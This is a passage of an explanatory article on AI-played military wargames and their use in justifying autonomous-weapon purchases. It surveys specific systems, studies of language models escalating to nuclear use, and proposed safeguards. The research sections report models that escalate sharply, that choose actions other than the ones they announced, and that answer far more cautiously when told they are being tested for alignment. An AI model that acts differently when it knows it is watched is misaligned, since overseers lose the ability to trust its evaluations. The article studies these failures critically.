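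- Did any team have to do without the autonomous weapon and spend the same money on something else?
- Was Red free to win? Organisers sometimes have to overrule Red, but they should list each occasion and explain how it affected the result. Van Riper did this for Millennium Challenge, and he rated several of the restrictions as minor.
- Did the autonomy ever fail during play? If not, the game tested the plan on the assumption that the weapon works.
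- How many times did they play, and what did they change? Three teams with three different missions amount to three games, each played once.
- Who decided how well the weapon works? The rules and the figures behind them should be public. If they are secret, someone with a security clearance and no stake in the purchase should check them.

A reader can list the steps in a story that have to happen before anyone needs the weapon, and estimate how many futures out of a hundred would include each one. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer mistakes when they thought in numbers of cases instead of percentages. The reader can then change one step, such as the jamming in the navy's story, and see whether anyone would still need the weapon.

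## What changes when AI plays the wargame?

AI players let a staff play the same wargame hundreds of times and change one assumption between runs, which would be slow and expensive with human players. The extra runs do little to show whether the other assumptions are right, because they all use the same model and the same weapon performance figures. The Pentagon is paying for several such systems. As far as the public record shows, none of them has yet changed a requirement for an autonomous weapon.

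### How a language model plays

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is software that has learned from an enormous amount of text to plausibly continue whatever a user types. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) described an early system in which people, models or a mixture of both could handle each stage of a game, from preparing the scenario to analysing the result.

For the imaginary navy drone, the staff might give a model two pages about the islands and ask for a full scenario. One copy of the model commands Red and a second commands Blue. A third copy reads both sets of orders and writes an account of what happened, which becomes the starting point for the next turn. When the game ends, a short program starts another. After a thousand games, another copy of the model sorts the reports by which side won and which weapons it used.

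*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) examines how experts at the US Army University write scenarios for large exercises. It proposes dividing the work among several specialised models that assist the human writers. The models can draw on past operations, current politics and doctrine. That suits training, but a staff trying to anticipate the weapons of 2038 may get little more than a rearrangement of what the army already believes.

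Judging is the riskiest job to hand over to AI. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that the model's words then determine both what a side attempts and what happens in the simulated world. If Blue's model writes that its drones find and destroy every launcher, the judging model may accept this because it reads like a competent plan. A human adjudicator might ask who commands all the drones, as one did about RAND's swarm over Taiwan.

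A conventional simulation can determine who wins instead of an AI model. According to NextGen Defense, GenWar, a system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), converts a user's plain-language description of a battle into detailed inputs for a combat simulation called AFSIM. Somebody still has to enter how often the drone recognises a launcher.

AI can also help without playing. Chretien (2026), in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, used AI-assisted coding to replay a logistics game with new random numbers each time. Replaying the game this way reduces the effect of unlucky dice rolls on the overall results.

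### GenWar, Thunderforge and Ender's Foundry

Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (March 2025) presents GenWar as a way to automate much of the work of designing, setting up and running wargames. That October, APL announced a GenWar Lab, under Kevin Mather, to support wargames and tabletop exercises for military decision-makers (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). Army Times reported that the lab would open in 2026, with AI agents acting as staff advisers or enemy leaders.

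The laboratory has also been adapting GenWar and a companion system, SAGE, for classified networks, where they could use secret data about real adversaries. Congress's auditors had found that outside organisations often run games without such data. Using it should make Red more realistic, but will also make the results harder for outsiders to check.

Thunderforge is mainly a planning tool. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, hired Scale AI in March 2025 to build a prototype for commanders in Europe and the Pacific. The unit promised language models, simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming", and the value of the contract is secret (Defense One, *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*, 2025). The programme's leader, Bryce Goodman, said that military planning relies on decades-old technology and cannot keep up with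 modern war (Breaking Defense, 2025). Scale AI called for "careful human supervision" of such systems in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025).

In May 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, its annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources (Defense One, 2025). Regional commanders can now write requirements without sponsorship from a military service, so a single headquarters could run Thunderforge and base a requirement on the result. Using the tool in an exercise is still very different from citing it as a reason to buy a drone, and little seems to have become public since about how well it worked.

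Ender's Foundry is one of seven priority projects in the January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026). Its purpose is to speed up "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". "Sim-dev" presumably means that developers use simulation results to change a product, and "sim-ops" that simulations and military operations inform each other. If so, the project could influence weapon design more directly than an ordinary wargame does. In April 2026, the department's AI office still listed the project but named no weapon that had come out of it.

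The Pentagon project's name evidently comes from *Ender's Game*, a 1985 novel about a boy who thinks he is practising on a simulator. RealClearPolicy's *AI in an Age of Humanity* (2026) recounts how he discovers that he has been commanding real ships and hitting real targets. The novel could serve as a warning about people who fight through a screen without knowing what they are doing. The project is meant to keep the Pentagon ahead of its enemies, and the name is weak evidence that anyone there drew a lesson from the plot.

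Funding and experiments have continued. In September 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed an $80 million agreement with CodeMetal for WarMatrix, another wargaming project. In October, US Marines and other service members were preparing to play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*).

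### What happened when models ran the crisis

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries. All five showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The simulations were very abstract, which may have contributed to the escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested models' military decisions for legal risk and civilian harm, cites a hypothesis that abstract computer games encourage escalation because they hide the human costs.

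The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with the 214 people who had played their game about an AI weapon near Taiwan. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and shifted with changes to the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. This is a serious weakness if a model plays Red, because the Red player is supposed to think like a particular enemy.

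Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

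At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by choice and twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond what it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 seemed almost pacifist in games without a deadline and lost all of them against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

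Payne's rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In some prompts, Payne told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may therefore just have been playing the game well.

League and Dawson found some support for this explanation. In their game, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Missiles were launched only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let the models write their own moves, so they don't claim their results are conclusive.

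### Under 2 per cent, or 95 per cent?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from CSIS and Scale AI, found that models rarely choose to use nuclear weapons. Eight models chose among fixed responses to 151 situations written by experts. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, although the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

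Part of the difference from Payne's 95 per cent arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns and so about 31 separate choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the models and the pressure that builds as two players keep responding to each other.

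The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when acting for North Korea but 10 per cent for the United States, which might reflect real differences in policy. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether the models were more or less cautious than people.

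Scale AI, which helped to build this benchmark, is also Thunderforge's contractor, so it has an interest in how the public sees models in defence. But these results do not make the models look good, and the researchers released the scenarios and answers for others to check.

Chupilkin (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. Each of 20 models rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average rating was 21, but it fell to 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it.

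A wargame organiser also has to write instructions for the players, and a few words could make Red reckless or timid. In a game about what to buy, a reckless Red makes almost any defensive weapon look necessary, and a timid one may never attack.

### A thousand runs of the same idea

Suppose the navy's staff plays its game 1,000 times, and Blue's model outputs a request for autonomous drones in 870 of them. The margin of error is only about two percentage points, but the figure measures how often this model requests drones when given these instructions, not how often a real fleet would need them. If the scenario wrongly assumes that the enemy can jam every radio link, all 1,000 games contain the mistake.

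An AI commander can also write separate orders for 500 drones in one turn, so the game might never show that a human operator can supervise only a few. To reveal this problem, the staff would have to limit the number of orders.

A model may suggest drone swarms because of its training text, which may well include stories about them, think-tank reports that recommend them and news articles about both. Three such documents can look like three independent reasons to buy a swarm even if all three started from the same assumption about jamming. Useful Fiction has a web page for language models, and a model's output could repeat that page's claims about *Ghost Fleet* to a staff officer who has never heard of the company. Bächle and Bareis already treat fiction and language-model simulations as related ways of imagining future wars to inform decisions.

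No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether models repeat military fiction and old reports as if they were findings. Some evidence suggests they do. Payne suggests that Cold War writing about usable tactical nuclear weapons might explain the models' behaviour. League and Dawson quote a similar view from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think the training text contains far more about coercion than about calming a crisis. In Jensen and colleagues' smaller check of written reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so the models were clearly drawing on published policy.

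*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether a language's cultural associations could make models more restrained. Some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This would be expected if Japanese writing about nuclear weapons had shaped the answers, but safety training may also work differently across languages.

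*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that models' behaviour changes much as the main theories of international relations predict. This could mean that the models are realistic players, or that they are reproducing theories from their training data, whether or not real leaders behave that way.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply how training texts affect a model's choice of weapons. They could train one copy of an open model on fiction and reports about drone swarms, train another on the same amount of text about something else, and give both the same scenario and budget. If the first copy asked for many more swarms, its request would be weak evidence that a navy needs them. A staff without the means to train a model could describe each weapon only by its range, price and accuracy, without words such as "drone", and see whether the model still chooses the swarms.

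### The case for AI games

Wargames with human players are expensive, and outsiders seldom see how they work. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI tools would let academics, civil servants and concerned citizens run their own games and bring a wider range of ideas into foreign policy. A group that doubts the case for an autonomous weapon could then test a military service's assumptions, if the service publishes them.

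The speed of AI players also makes better experiments practical. With them, the Mitchell Institute could have compared its drones with fighters or missiles of the same price, over hundreds of games each. Payne thinks models could play thousands of games about a crisis and that the findings could inform "force structure design", which is close to setting requirements. He adds that researchers must first establish where the models do and don't reason like people.

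League and Dawson give another reason to include AI advisers in wargames. Governments will probably use AI to advise on real crises, so a game without AI advisers may misrepresent how a headquarters will make decisions. In a game that includes them, a model's odd behaviour is worth studying because the real adviser might behave the same way.

Sceptics doubt that a model can replace human players. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. In the Air Force's 2020 game, the officer playing China refused instructions to invade Taiwan, which a model would probably have followed.

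### Safeguards

Matlin makes the strictest proposal, which is that no game using language models should inform planning, doctrine or policy without a safety case, a documented and auditable argument that the game is safe for that purpose. Until a game has one, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in AI systems that might influence decisions. Matlin's list of dangers includes "decision laundering", which presumably means presenting a choice already made as the result of a game. A requirement for an autonomous weapon would be an obvious place for this, because a report that the AI chose an option in 870 games out of 1,000 sounds much more neutral than a statement that the staff wanted it.

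Other researchers propose safeguards that a staff could adopt immediately. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the answers, changing the countries and checking whether the list of options leaves out something the models would have chosen. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models picked it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of other answers. Organisers who give an AI player ten types of drone to choose from should also check whether it would have chosen something else. Chupilkin suggests comparing runs in which it is obvious that the model is being tested with runs in which this is less obvious.

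*Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies advice from traditional wargaming to AI judges. It cites analyst Stephen Downes-Martin, who warned that adjudicators are "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers, and that organisers should study their behaviour as closely as the players'. It also cites a British handbook that asks adjudicators to give their reasons, state how confident they are and let someone challenge their rulings. Staff running a wargame could save every ruling the AI judge makes, have another company's model judge the same moves, and send any disagreements to a person who knows the weapon.

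Two models may still make the same mistake, so some checks have to come from outside the software. Human teams could play a few of the thousand games, and the Mindgame tournament may show how differently people and AI fight with drone swarms. Test engineers could supply the weapon's performance figures. If the imaginary navy drone tells a launcher from a lorry only fifteen times out of twenty in trials, instead of the required nineteen, the staff can enter the lower figure and find out by the afternoon whether Blue still chooses the drone.
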